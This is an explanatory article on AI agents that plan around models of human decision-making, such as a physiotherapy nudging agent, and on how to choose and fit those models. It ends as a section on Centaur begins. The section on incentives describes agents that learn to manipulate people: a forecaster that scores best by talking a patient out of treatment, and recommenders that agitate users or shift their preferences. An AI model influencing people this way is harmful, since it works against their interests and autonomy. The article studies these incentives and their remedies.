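# Designing AI agents around generative models of human behaviour

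## Agents that plan around a model of the person

A generative model of behaviour assigns probabilities to the choices a person might make in a situation, so it can simulate those choices. Designers build some AI agents around such a model. A self-driving car may use one to predict whether the driver behind will brake if it merges, and a health app may use one to decide which message, if any, to send to someone who keeps skipping exercises. Designers hope that an agent that estimates people's responses in advance will choose better than one that treats people as noise or moving obstacles.

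To build an agent that plans around a model of the person, the designer first picks a model of how people turn goals and beliefs into actions. The agent then infers the person's goals from their past behaviour. It uses the model and the inferred goals to simulate how the person would respond to each action it could take, and takes the action with the best predicted result. What the person does next becomes new evidence, and the agent repeats the process. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts choices from goals and beliefs a forward model, and one that infers goals from choices an inverse model. An inverse model usually contains a forward model, because judging whether a goal explains a choice requires estimating how likely that choice would be under that goal.

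In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built an agent for tasks that demand weeks of effort with little immediate return, such as physiotherapy. Their model patient moves along a chain of states towards a recovered shoulder, or drops out. The agent estimates how little weight the patient gives to the future and how unpleasant the exercises are, and works out at which points on the chain an intervention would change the patient's decision. It then guides the patient through imagining the future, offers something to reduce the burden of the exercises, or leaves the patient alone. All of the patients were simulated, and the researchers say that nobody had yet verified the model psychologically.

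### The parts of the model

A patient with an injured shoulder might decide each evening whether to do a set of exercises. The usual mathematical description of such a series of decisions is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states the patient can be in (how strong the shoulder is tonight), the actions available (exercise or skip), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there.

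The reward function gives outcomes a numerical score, and the model assumes the person pursues a high total, which may differ from what is good for them. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function and beliefs into a policy, and it includes whatever errors and limits the designer attributes to the person. Two people with the same reward function and different planners will behave differently, which makes it hard for an agent to infer goals from behaviour.

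Now some numbers. Exercising costs the patient effort worth 3 tonight and brings a benefit worth 5 one step later, while skipping is worth 0. With discount factor $\gamma$, the net value of exercising is $5\gamma - 3$. To get from values to choices, most of the work in this field uses the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta V(a'))}$$

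Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$, counting discounted later rewards, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient, which says how reliably the person picks the option they value more. With two options the rule depends only on the difference between their values, and for the patient it reduces to $1/(1+\exp(-\beta(5\gamma-3)))$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives:

| Discount factor | Benefit as felt tonight | Net value of exercising | Chance of exercising |
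|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The shoulder, the exercises and the benefit are the same in every row; only the weight on tomorrow differs. The coefficient $\beta$ matters too. At $\beta = 0$ the patient tosses a coin whatever the values are. At $\beta = 5$ the patient with discount factor 0.5 exercises on 8% of evenings instead of 38%, because a small disadvantage now nearly settles the matter. (Only the product of $\beta$ and value enters the formula, so a patient who feels everything twice as strongly and chooses half as reliably looks exactly the same.)

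The second step of the loop, inference, is needed because different causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose another patient has a discount factor of 0.9 but finds the exercises more painful, with an effort of 5. The net value is still −0.5 and the chance of exercising is still 0.38. A message that brings the future to mind would do little for this patient, who already hardly discounts it, but gentler exercises might help a lot. Nofshin and colleagues also find, in their longer chain, that simulated people with different parameters need different interventions at different stages.

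### Why influence comes with the optimisation

An agent that acts alone has a familiar problem. It looks for the policy $\pi_A$ that makes its expected utility as large as possible, where utility means the agent's own score, which the designer sets and which may have little to do with the person's reward function. Once a person is involved, the score depends on what they do as well. The roboticist Anca Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, writes the change as a move from maximising $\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_A)]$ to maximising

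$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_A, \pi_H)]$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person's policy. The notation looks harmless, but $\pi_H$ is partly a response to $\pi_A$. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can optimise against a weather forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. People do respond to what an agent does.

Let $x$ stand for how insistently an agent prompts the patient, and $p(x)$ for the resulting chance of exercise. The agent's expected utility is $U(x, p(x))$, and its slope has two terms:

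$$\frac{dU}{dx} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{dp}{dx}$$

The first term is the direct effect of prompting, such as the cost of a message. The second is what the agent gains by changing what the patient does. An optimiser follows the sum of the two, so the agent can learn to influence the patient without being instructed to. The second term disappears only if the agent's score does not depend on what the patient does, or if the patient does not respond. In robotics, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) reach the same two conditions in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, which confines influence to settings where the robot's performance depends on the human's actions and the human is willing to change those actions in response.

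Suppose a message can raise the patient's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 for one evening, and the agent earns 1 if the patient exercises but loses $c$ for sending the message. The agent's expected reward is 0.38 if it stays silent and $0.82 - c$ if it sends the message, so it sends the message whenever $c$ is below 0.44. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a score of this form for an AI assistant that infers a person's cognitive limits. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for intervening, which includes the load on the person's attention.

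An agent that plans around a model of a person can influence that person even when nobody programmed it to. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an autonomous car that assumes the human driver will respond to its actions in the way that maximises a reward function learned beforehand from driving data. Cars that treat people as obstacles tend to get stuck at junctions or never manage to merge. This car sometimes merged in front of people because the model predicted that they would slow down. When its reward was higher if the human went first at an intersection, it began to back up, which in effect told the other driver to go. Dragan writes that this coordination "naturally emerges" from the optimisation. In a driving simulator, the car's predictions were accurate enough for it to earn significantly more reward than a car that treated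 people as obstacles.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the point into a theorem. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, including the agent's decision and its utility. For an agent making a single decision, an incentive to control some variable as a means to utility is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Their example is a recommender system that is scored on clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the opinions lie on such a path. They suggest that an agitated user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case a recommender could gain by agitating people. The theorem shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether a particular system will find the behaviour that exploits it.

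The patient example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent is scored only on how accurately it forecasts whether the patient will exercise, and it can send messages before it forecasts. If it sends nothing, its best forecast is "skip", which is right on 62% of evenings. An encouraging message that raises the discount factor to 0.9 makes "exercise" right on 82% of evenings. A message that dwells on tonight's discomfort lowers the discount factor to 0.1 and makes "skip" right on 92%. An agent built only to predict would therefore score highest by sending the discouraging message and talking the patient out of treatment.

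None of this requires an explicit model of the person. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that any recommender trained for long-run results has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that even systems trained on short-term measures might come to shift preferences, because companies repeatedly retrain and tune them and keep the versions that make money. Designers can at least inspect an explicit model for this effect.

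One remedy is to remove the agent's incentive to change the person. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original user, so that changing the user's opinions gains it nothing. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that if the click model is built from past users' data, as is common in practice, a change in how people react to content also changes the predictions, so the incentive may remain. The remedy doesn't suit physiotherapy, because an agent scored on what the patient would have done without it has no incentive to help. Where changing behaviour is the purpose, the designer has to keep the incentive and limit how the agent may act on it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a recent proposal with the same loop, has the agent predict the outcomes of candidate interventions but lets it choose only among those that pass tests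 of consent, safety, uncertainty and reversibility.

### Predicting, changing and serving

An agent can use a model that predicts people well without being good for them. There are two gaps between accurate prediction and benefit, and the first is between predicting a choice and changing it. Predicting a choice means giving accurate probabilities for what a person will do. Changing it means making them do something different from what they would otherwise have done, so the relevant quantity is the difference between two probabilities, which for the patient is 0.82 minus 0.38. A model can be accurate about people left alone and wrong about how they respond to a message, because the message creates a situation that the earlier data may not contain.

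An agent can also influence people to predict them better. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots steer people into situations where their next move will reveal their goals.

An agent that serves a person needs a standard for what is good for them, which neither of these supplies. Mathematically, an agent that serves people can look just like one that exploits them. Dragan also describes a robot that hands objects to people. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they must then twist an arm to put it on a shelf. The robot predicts this short-sightedness and holds the mug so that the comfortable grasp is also a good one for the shelf. It makes the same kind of calculation as the merging car, but scores the person's comfort instead of the car's progress.

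*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalises that substitution as a cooperative game in which the human and the robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. This is probably the clearest definition of what it would mean for such an agent to serve someone. However, it depends heavily on the human's reward function being the right standard and staying fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that when an AI can alter a person's reward function, existing alignment techniques may systematically favour questionable kinds of influence.

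Even with fixed rewards, the standard for judging which choice is better can be unclear. By the patient's own weighting this evening, exercising is worth −0.5, so skipping is better. Without discounting, exercising is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the patient should exercise. Collecting more data about the patient's evenings won't show which weighting to use. Nofshin and colleagues address this by limiting the agent to people who already have a long-term goal, which the agent must not change. That seems reasonable for someone who has signed up for physiotherapy, but it helps less when a person has no stated goal or has several that conflict.

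Asking people whether they liked the agent also does not show whether it influenced their decisions or did them any good. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that tailoring the AI to a participant's context changed what participants decided, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI.

### Where the design came from

Running a model of decisions backwards, to infer goals from actions, comes partly from cognitive science, where the aim was to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, described this understanding as inverting a generative model. An observer assumes that others act more or less rationally towards their goals, given the obstacles in their way, and asks which goal would make the observed movement likely. In a simple world of moving figures, their model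 could infer a figure's goal and predict what it would do when the obstacles changed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, called the approach inverse planning, the name still used today.

Machine learning researchers came to much the same problem from the engineering side. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as recovering the reward function from behaviour that is optimal in an MDP. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They also recognised that a large set of reward functions will fit the same behaviour. In this classical version the observer only watches. Roboticists put the inferred reward inside a planner and let the machine act on it, which introduces the second term of the slope. *Building machines that learn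 and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) proposes AI "thought partners" that explicitly model a collaborator's goals, possibly false beliefs and limited mental resources.

The aim of changing people's choices comes from behavioural economics. "Choice architecture", Richard Thaler's term, means using psychological insights to nudge people's choices without changing the objective value of the options. Its principles are qualitative, so a designer may know that first impressions matter but not by how much. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) asked whether quantitative models could do better, and announced a competition to find out. Their task has 100 rounds of choosing between two options, each of which must carry a reward in exactly 25 rounds, and the designer places the rewards to draw as many choices as possible to option 1. A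 choice architect might put option 1's rewards early and option 2's late. With a simulated chooser that learns from past rewards by a known formula, that schedule drew 55% of choices to option 1, and a schedule optimised for the formula drew 64%. A schedule optimised for a different model of learning drew 53% from the same chooser, less than the architect's rule-of-thumb schedule.

So the engineer's advantage depends on having the right model. The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths write that engineers regularly ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, in a format ready to use in a control system, and that they have to reply that no such model exists.

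## Choosing a model of how people decide

With no ready-made model of human behaviour on offer, a designer has to pick one and live with its faults. Ho and Griffiths suggest two criteria: how accurately the model predicts choices in the situation at hand, and how well it carries over to situations nobody has recorded. Researchers have tended to make progress on one at the expense of the other. The models in this section are hand-built, meaning that a theorist wrote down the form of the equation and only a few numbers remain to be estimated. (Neural networks can learn the form as well, but they need far more data.)

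### Expected utility and prospect theory

Expected utility theory scores an uncertain option by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With the softmax rule on top, the chance of choosing option $a$ is

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the outcomes, the $p_i$ their probabilities and $u$ the utility function. The model assumes that people know what might happen and how likely it is, take all of it into account, and make only random slips, which become rarer as the gap in value grows. Its great advantage is that it applies anywhere. Once the designer has the utilities, predictions for a new situation follow without new data, which helps explain why it is such a common assumption in interactive systems and econometrics.

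People break this model's rules, and psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented the violations since the 1970s. The noise term also has problems. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, objects that fixed preferences and constant noise leave out how a person's knowledge, energy and motivation change during an interaction. A less obvious problem is that softmax gives every option its own share of the probability, even when two options are identical. The physiotherapy patient with discount factor 0.5 exercises on 38% of evenings when the choice is between one exercise sheet and skipping. If a second, identical sheet is added, the formula gives 55%. Hardly anyone would exercise more because of a duplicate sheet, but an agent planning with this model would have a reason to provide one.

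Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, keeps the sum and changes both of its terms:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i w(p_i)\, v(x_i)\Big)$$

The function $v$ measures gains and losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and is steeper for losses. The function $w$ distorts probabilities. A common choice is $w(p) = p^{\delta}/(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta})^{1/\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.61$, a 5% chance counts as about 13%.

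Suppose a leaflet warns the patient with discount factor 0.9 that each session carries a 5% risk of a flare-up that evening, and the patient assigns a flare-up a value of −10. Under expected utility, the warning lowers the net value of exercising by 0.5, and the chance of exercising falls from 0.82 to 0.73. Under prospect theory, if the flare-up counts double because it is a loss, the warning lowers the net value by about 2.6, and the chance falls to roughly 0.25.

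That prediction applies to a patient who has read the odds. People who learn the odds from experience tend to make the opposite error and give rare events too little weight. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, favour the explanation that people base each choice on a small sample of remembered outcomes. A patient who goes by five remembered sessions has a 77% chance of recalling no flare-up ($0.95^5$). So a designer who fits prospect theory to people's reactions to leaflets may get the direction of the error wrong when applying it in the second month of treatment.

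Prospect theory also predicts less well than its fame suggests, even for choices from description. Variants of it dominate research on risky choice, according to *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*. The organisers of a 2015 prediction competition made sure to include tasks that show the regularities it captures, but the winning model was a collection of heuristics from the psychological literature.

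### Learning from prediction errors

Neither theory has anything to say about how people learn. Reinforcement-learning models fill that gap by giving each option a running value $Q$ and moving it part of the way towards each new reward $R$:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha\,(R_t - Q_t)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves.

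With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward counted as 1, an option whose value starts at 0 rises to 0.3 after one reward. A second reward raises it to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51, and a trial with no reward then lowers it to 0.51 − 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.357. If the alternative is an untried option with a value of 0, and $\beta = 3$, the softmax rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−3 × 0.357)) = 0.74 that the person chooses the first option again.

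The 0.357 is the sum of 0.21 for the second reward and 0.147 for the first. In general, an outcome $n$ trials before the latest one has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^n$. The model therefore assumes that people keep a single number for each option and that the influence of old outcomes fades smoothly. It takes little computation, and its prediction errors correlate with recorded brain activity, which helps explain why it became popular.

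The best-documented omission from the prediction-error model is people's tendency to repeat their past choices. In the data that Erev and colleagues reanalysed, participants in the second study repeated their previous choice on about 80% of trials, whereas the fitted model predicted between 53% and 66%. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared reward learning alone with a model that adds a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of reward. The combined model fitted better for 211 of 213 participants, and on average the repetition term had more weight than the learned values. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* also found that a term for the longer history of a person's own choices improved the fit. The best model in that study was a Bayesian learner, and every Bayesian learner outperformed every simple prediction-error model.

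People also notice patterns in rewards that a fading average can't represent. *Predictive decision making driven by multiple time-linked reward representations* found that participants extrapolated trends, so poor rewards further in the past could make an improving option more attractive. A simple prediction-error model doesn't reproduce this, but one that also tracks the longer-run history of prediction errors does. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, argue that people are drawn to regular sequences of rewards even when the regularity earns them nothing extra, which models of reward learning alone don't explain.

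### CATIE

Suppose the patient's shoulder needs a day to recover, so it feels good after exercise only every other evening. A prediction-error learner with a learning rate of 0.3 eventually alternates between estimating the value of exercise at 0.59 after a good evening and 0.41 after a bad one, so its estimate is highest just before a session that will hurt.

Plonsky and Erev proposed a model that handles such cases in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). Its name, CATIE, stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. The contingent average works by matching. The modelled person looks at the last $k$ outcomes, recalls the earlier trials that followed the same run of outcomes, and picks the option with the best average payoff on those trials:

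$$\bar{R}_k(a) = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{j \in M_k} R_j(a)$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of past trials that followed the same $k$ outcomes as the present one. With $k = 1$ the patient soon learns that a good evening follows a bad one. On other trials the modelled person follows a recent trend, repeats the last choice, or explores, which is more likely after a surprise. In outline, then, the probability of a choice is a mixture over the four modes,

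$$P(a) = \sum_m q_m P_m(a)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability of being in mode $m$ and $P_m(a)$ the probability of choosing $a$ in that mode.

The main evidence for this design is how people react to rare events. After a rare success from a risky option, the chance of choosing that option again is relatively high on the next trial, falls to a minimum on the one after, climbs for about 15 trials and then declines. CATIE can produce this pattern, while an average that gives smoothly decreasing weight to older outcomes cannot do so by itself. CATIE also outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 prediction tournament.

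How much pattern-matching people do is less clear. An earlier model by Plonsky and colleagues, which combined contingent averages with trend-following, needed $k = 14$ to reproduce the wave. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, point out that this implies 16,384 possible histories, for participants who had only a hundred trials to learn from. CATIE needs less memory. In Feher da Silva and colleagues' experiment, 84 people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come next, one of which came up at random 70% of the time. About 85% of participants seemed to search for patterns, but only one or two outcomes back. This search reduced performance by an estimated 6%, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes. They also note that the wave could come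 from a belief that a loss is "due" after a long run without one.

For an agent designer, CATIE's main drawback is its narrow scope. It describes repeated choices with visible outcomes, and it leaves out discounting and beliefs about the future. It therefore offers little help on a patient's first evening, or with a treatment whose benefit arrives in six weeks. It is also not a safe substitute for the simpler learning model. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, the schedule optimised for CATIE did worse than a rule of thumb when used on a prediction-error learner.

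### Errors as saved effort

CATIE lists mechanisms without explaining why people should have them, so it is hard to know which will dominate somewhere new. Resource-rational models start from an explanation: thinking is costly, and people make good use of the limited amount they can do. One way to write this is to let the person choose a policy $\pi$ that maximises expected value minus a price for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$, which is what they would do without thinking:

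$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V(a)] - \mu\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The term $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\mu$ is the price per unit of distance. For a single decision the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\big(V(a)/\mu\big)$$

If the default treats all options equally, this is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1/\mu$. Here the randomness in people's choices comes from not thinking very hard, whereas expected utility theorists would call it slips.

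The two accounts give different predictions when the default is uneven. Suppose the patient would skip on 80% of evenings without thinking, and that $\mu = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the chance of exercising is 0.13 instead of 0.38. A message that raises the discount factor to 0.9 raises the chance to 0.53 instead of 0.82, because the habit of skipping still lowers it. If the agent also makes the decision easier to think through, so that $\mu$ falls to 0.25, the chance rises to 0.99. But making the decision easier without sending the message would lower the chance from 0.13 to 0.03, because the patient would act more consistently on the low value they place on exercise.

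*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) extends this to people who have imperfect beliefs as well as limited attention. Its model applies separate penalties for departing from default actions, from prior assumptions about how the world works, and from default ways of updating beliefs. The weights on these penalties describe how flexible, optimistic and adaptive a decision-maker appears to be, which a reward function alone would not show.

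Other resource-rational models treat thinking itself as a series of decisions. Each mental step takes some time or effort and gives the person a little more information, and the last step is to stop and act. The designer can write this as a Markov decision process whose actions are computations. Ho and Griffiths describe how this approach was applied to people choosing between three snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. If each moment of looking provides a noisy sample of a snack's value, the best policy is to look longer at the more valuable snacks, which matches what people do. Similar reasoning can explain some biases. For example, concentrating on extreme outcomes skews an estimate made from a few samples but also makes it more stable.

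A weakness of resource-rational models is that the designer has to specify which resource is limited and how heavily to penalise its use. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) warn in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that a suitably chosen cost function can make any policy optimal without meaningfully explaining the behaviour. A resource-rational model is somewhat more credible if a cost function estimated in one task predicts behaviour in another. If the designer has to invent a new cost function for each task, the model generalises no better than a list of biases.

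### Errors that repeat

The softmax model (often called Boltzmann rationality) treats each error as independent, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone with three routes to work, worth 4, 5 and 1, who takes the first route four days in a row. If the rewards are known, softmax still gives the second route a 72% chance on day five, because past choices don't change its prediction once the current state is known.

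Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies instead of to single actions or paths:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average. This is a starting guess about which policy the person has, and each observed action updates it by Bayes' rule. For the commuter, the new model puts the chance of the first route on day five at 73%.

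The prediction for the physiotherapy patient changes quickly with observation. Suppose there are only two policies, exercising on 90% of evenings or on 10%, and each is scored by one evening's value with discount factor 0.5 and $\beta = 1$. Before any observation, the first policy has a probability of 0.40 and the predicted chance of exercise is 0.42. The prediction rises to 0.79 after one evening of exercise and 0.89 after two, while the softmax prediction would still be 0.38.

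Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the situation and a string of random numbers as input. Each string corresponds to one policy, and they reward the network for policies that are both successful and varied. An agent watching a person can then work out which strings fit that person's behaviour. The training requires a simulation of the task and its reward function, but no human data.

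The two models' predictions were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The softmax model did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution was nearly as accurate as a network trained to imitate human players, although it had only the current game, lasting under three minutes, to adapt to each person. It also produced better AI partners than the softmax model, but these were tested with a network imitating people rather than with real people. Surprisingly, letting the partner remember the other player's earlier moves made little difference.

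The method still assumes that people act almost optimally under a reward function the designer knows. This is reasonable in a game with a score but doubtful in physiotherapy, where a patient who skips the exercises every evening may be making a consistent mistake or may hate doing them.

### Fitting the numbers

Whichever model the designer picks, its parameters usually come from maximum likelihood. For a candidate set of parameters $\theta$, the designer runs the model through the person's actual history, notes the probability it gave to each choice the person made, and adds up the logarithms:

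$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid \text{history before } t,\ \theta)$$

The best estimate is the $\theta$ with the highest total. (Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and avoids very small numbers.)

Take the earlier learner again, with $\beta$ fixed at 3. The person chooses the same option three times, with reward, reward and no reward, and then makes a fourth choice. The likelihood of all four choices is:

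| Learning rate | Fourth choice is the same option | Fourth choice is the other option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.218 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.291 | 0.106 |
| 0.9 | 0.256 | 0.190 |

The best of the three learning rates is 0.6 if the person stays and 0.9 if they switch. Four choices are too few to fit a model, but the same sensitivity remains, though weaker, over the number of choices used in experiments.

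More data doesn't help when different values of two parameters predict the same behaviour. Suppose the patient exercises on 11 of 30 evenings. The likelihood depends only on the product $\beta(5\gamma - 3)$, so a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5 with $\beta = 1.09$ and a discount factor of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.22$ fit equally well. But if the agent sends a message that raises the discount factor to 0.9, the first fit predicts exercise on 84% of evenings and the second on 58%.

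The standard precaution is a recovery test, in which the modeller simulates choices with known parameters, fits the model to them and checks whether the fit recovers the known values. Hunt (2020) did this for a range of learning models and found considerable uncertainty in the parameter estimates from short, simple tasks, because different combinations of parameters produced overlapping sequences of choices. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated choosers that combine reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. When one of these two influences had only a tenth of the weight, model comparison often selected a simpler model that left it out. Testing predictions on new choices did not always identify the right model either.

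A recovery test can only catch problems within the model, though. If the model leaves out something people do, the fitted parameters are distorted to account for it. Erev and colleagues simulated a prediction-error learner with a learning rate of 0.99 that chose at random on 1% of trials, then made it repeat its last choice on 90% of trials. Fitting a model with no term for repetition gave an estimate of 70% random choices instead of 1%. The fitted model also gave a risky option's share of choices as 48%, when the true figure was 30%. A clinician reading those numbers would mistake someone who usually repeats their last choice for someone who usually chooses at random.

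### Why fitted parameters are unstable

There is poor evidence that a learning rate or a discount factor is a stable fact about a person, which designers could measure once in a short game and use for months. Erev and colleagues had data from 246 people who chose repeatedly among three options, under conditions that differed only in the level of a tax on one option. When the prediction-error model was fitted separately to each condition, it gave the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 0.50. With parameters fitted to the same person's choices under the other tax levels, the figure was 0.36, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A model that assumes people rely on small samples of memories did better but also lost much of its accuracy, falling from 0.54 to 0.41.

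A model's parameter estimates for each person should also be stable between sessions, but when researchers bring people back to repeat a task, the two sets of estimates often agree only modestly. This is partly because people change. They remember the task, find a better strategy, or turn up tired. The rest is estimation error, which matters more when people differ less. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between people. If true learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 across people and the estimation error has one of 0.15, reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0225), or about 0.31. That is also the correlation to expect between two sessions even if nobody changes. Laboratory tasks can lower reliability further because experimenters prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows the effect, and people tend to differ little on those tasks.

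The same error weakens correlations with questionnaires. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.31 for the task and 0.8 for a questionnaire on impulsiveness, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. The true correlation may well be low too, because a questionnaire covers what someone usually does across many parts of life, while a task records a few minutes of choices for small stakes under unfamiliar rules. A weak correlation means that a designer can't set a patient's discount factor from a questionnaire filled in at the clinic, but it doesn't show that the parameter is meaningless.

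### What should decide the choice

The amount of data is the first limit on how complex a model can be. With thirty evenings of data on whether a patient exercised, the standard error of their average rate is about nine percentage points, so the data can support one or two personal parameters but not six. Strong theoretical assumptions help when datasets are small. In a competition that provided only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to beat general-purpose machine learning. Nofshin, in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, argues for small models because a behaviour-change agent must adapt to people before they lose interest and leave.

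Using data from other patients helps, but it can mislead if those patients make choices in a different way. In one simulation in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, choosers who alternated earned more than those who repeated their choices. Pooling the two groups made it look as if reward caused switching.

How much the designer needs to interpret the parameters depends on what the agent will do with them. An agent that only forecasts whether the patient will exercise tonight may get most of its accuracy from a term for repeating yesterday's choice, and it matters little what that term represents. An agent that has to choose between sending a message about the future and offering a gentler set of exercises needs separate estimates of the discount factor and the burden, so a model that separates them is the better choice even if it predicts slightly worse.

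The hardest requirement is predicting what people will do in situations absent from the data, since nearly every agent that intervenes will take people into such situations. This favours models with explicit goals and beliefs, such as expected utility and the resource-rational family, because the designer can change the situation in the equations and derive a new prediction. CATIE and repetition terms describe what people do with a history they already have. But any prediction for a new situation is only as good as the assumption that the fitted parameters stay the same there, and the two fits to the patient's 30 evenings show how much the prediction can depend on that assumption. Sending the message on randomly chosen evenings for a few weeks would begin to show which fit is better, which more evenings without the message could not do.

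## Models learned from large sets of human choices

A designer who does not trust hand-built equations can train a neural network to learn both the form of the model and its parameters. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made in a large set of records. This method assumes very little about how people think, but it does assume that the records contain whatever influenced the choices, and that the people and situations an agent meets later will resemble the recorded ones.

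### Recurrent networks

A common network for repeated choices is the recurrent kind, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one trial to the next. After each trial the network updates the hidden state $h$ using the last choice $a$ and its reward $r$, then turns it into probabilities for the next choice:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad P(a_t = a) = \frac{\exp(w_a \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(w_{a'} \cdot h_t)}$$

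The weights $w_a$ convert the hidden state into a score for option $a$. The designer fits $\theta$ and the weights by maximum likelihood, as with a hand-built model, but may have to fit thousands of numbers instead of two or three.

The prediction-error learner is a special case in which the hidden state is its list of running values and $f$ is its update rule. Without that restriction, the network can also store a trend, a run of repeated choices or the time since the last flare-up, if that helps it predict. With enough records, it could learn that a physiotherapy patient's shoulder feels good only every other evening, even if the designer never considered that pattern.

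Thirty evenings from one patient are far too few to train the network, so the designer has to train it on many patients and hope that the hidden state adapts to a new patient within a few evenings. Also, none of the fitted parameters is labelled as a discount factor that a message might raise. Very small networks are a partial exception. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* describes work by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) on networks small enough for researchers to inspect what each one has learned, and by Eckstein and colleagues (2026), who combined neural modules with parts of a conventional learning model.

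Researchers also use learned models to measure how much a theory misses. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe a network trained on 82.8 million moves in 4-in-a-row, which exposed systematic failures in a theory of how players search for moves. Another network, trained on about 13,000 risky choice problems, captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Some designers train an agent to steer people by using a network fitted to people's choices in place of real people during training.

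### Centaur

A recurrent network trained on one task is of little use for another, because its inputs have fixed meanings. Language models don't have this limitation, since text can describe almost any experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build Centaur, a single model intended to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words.

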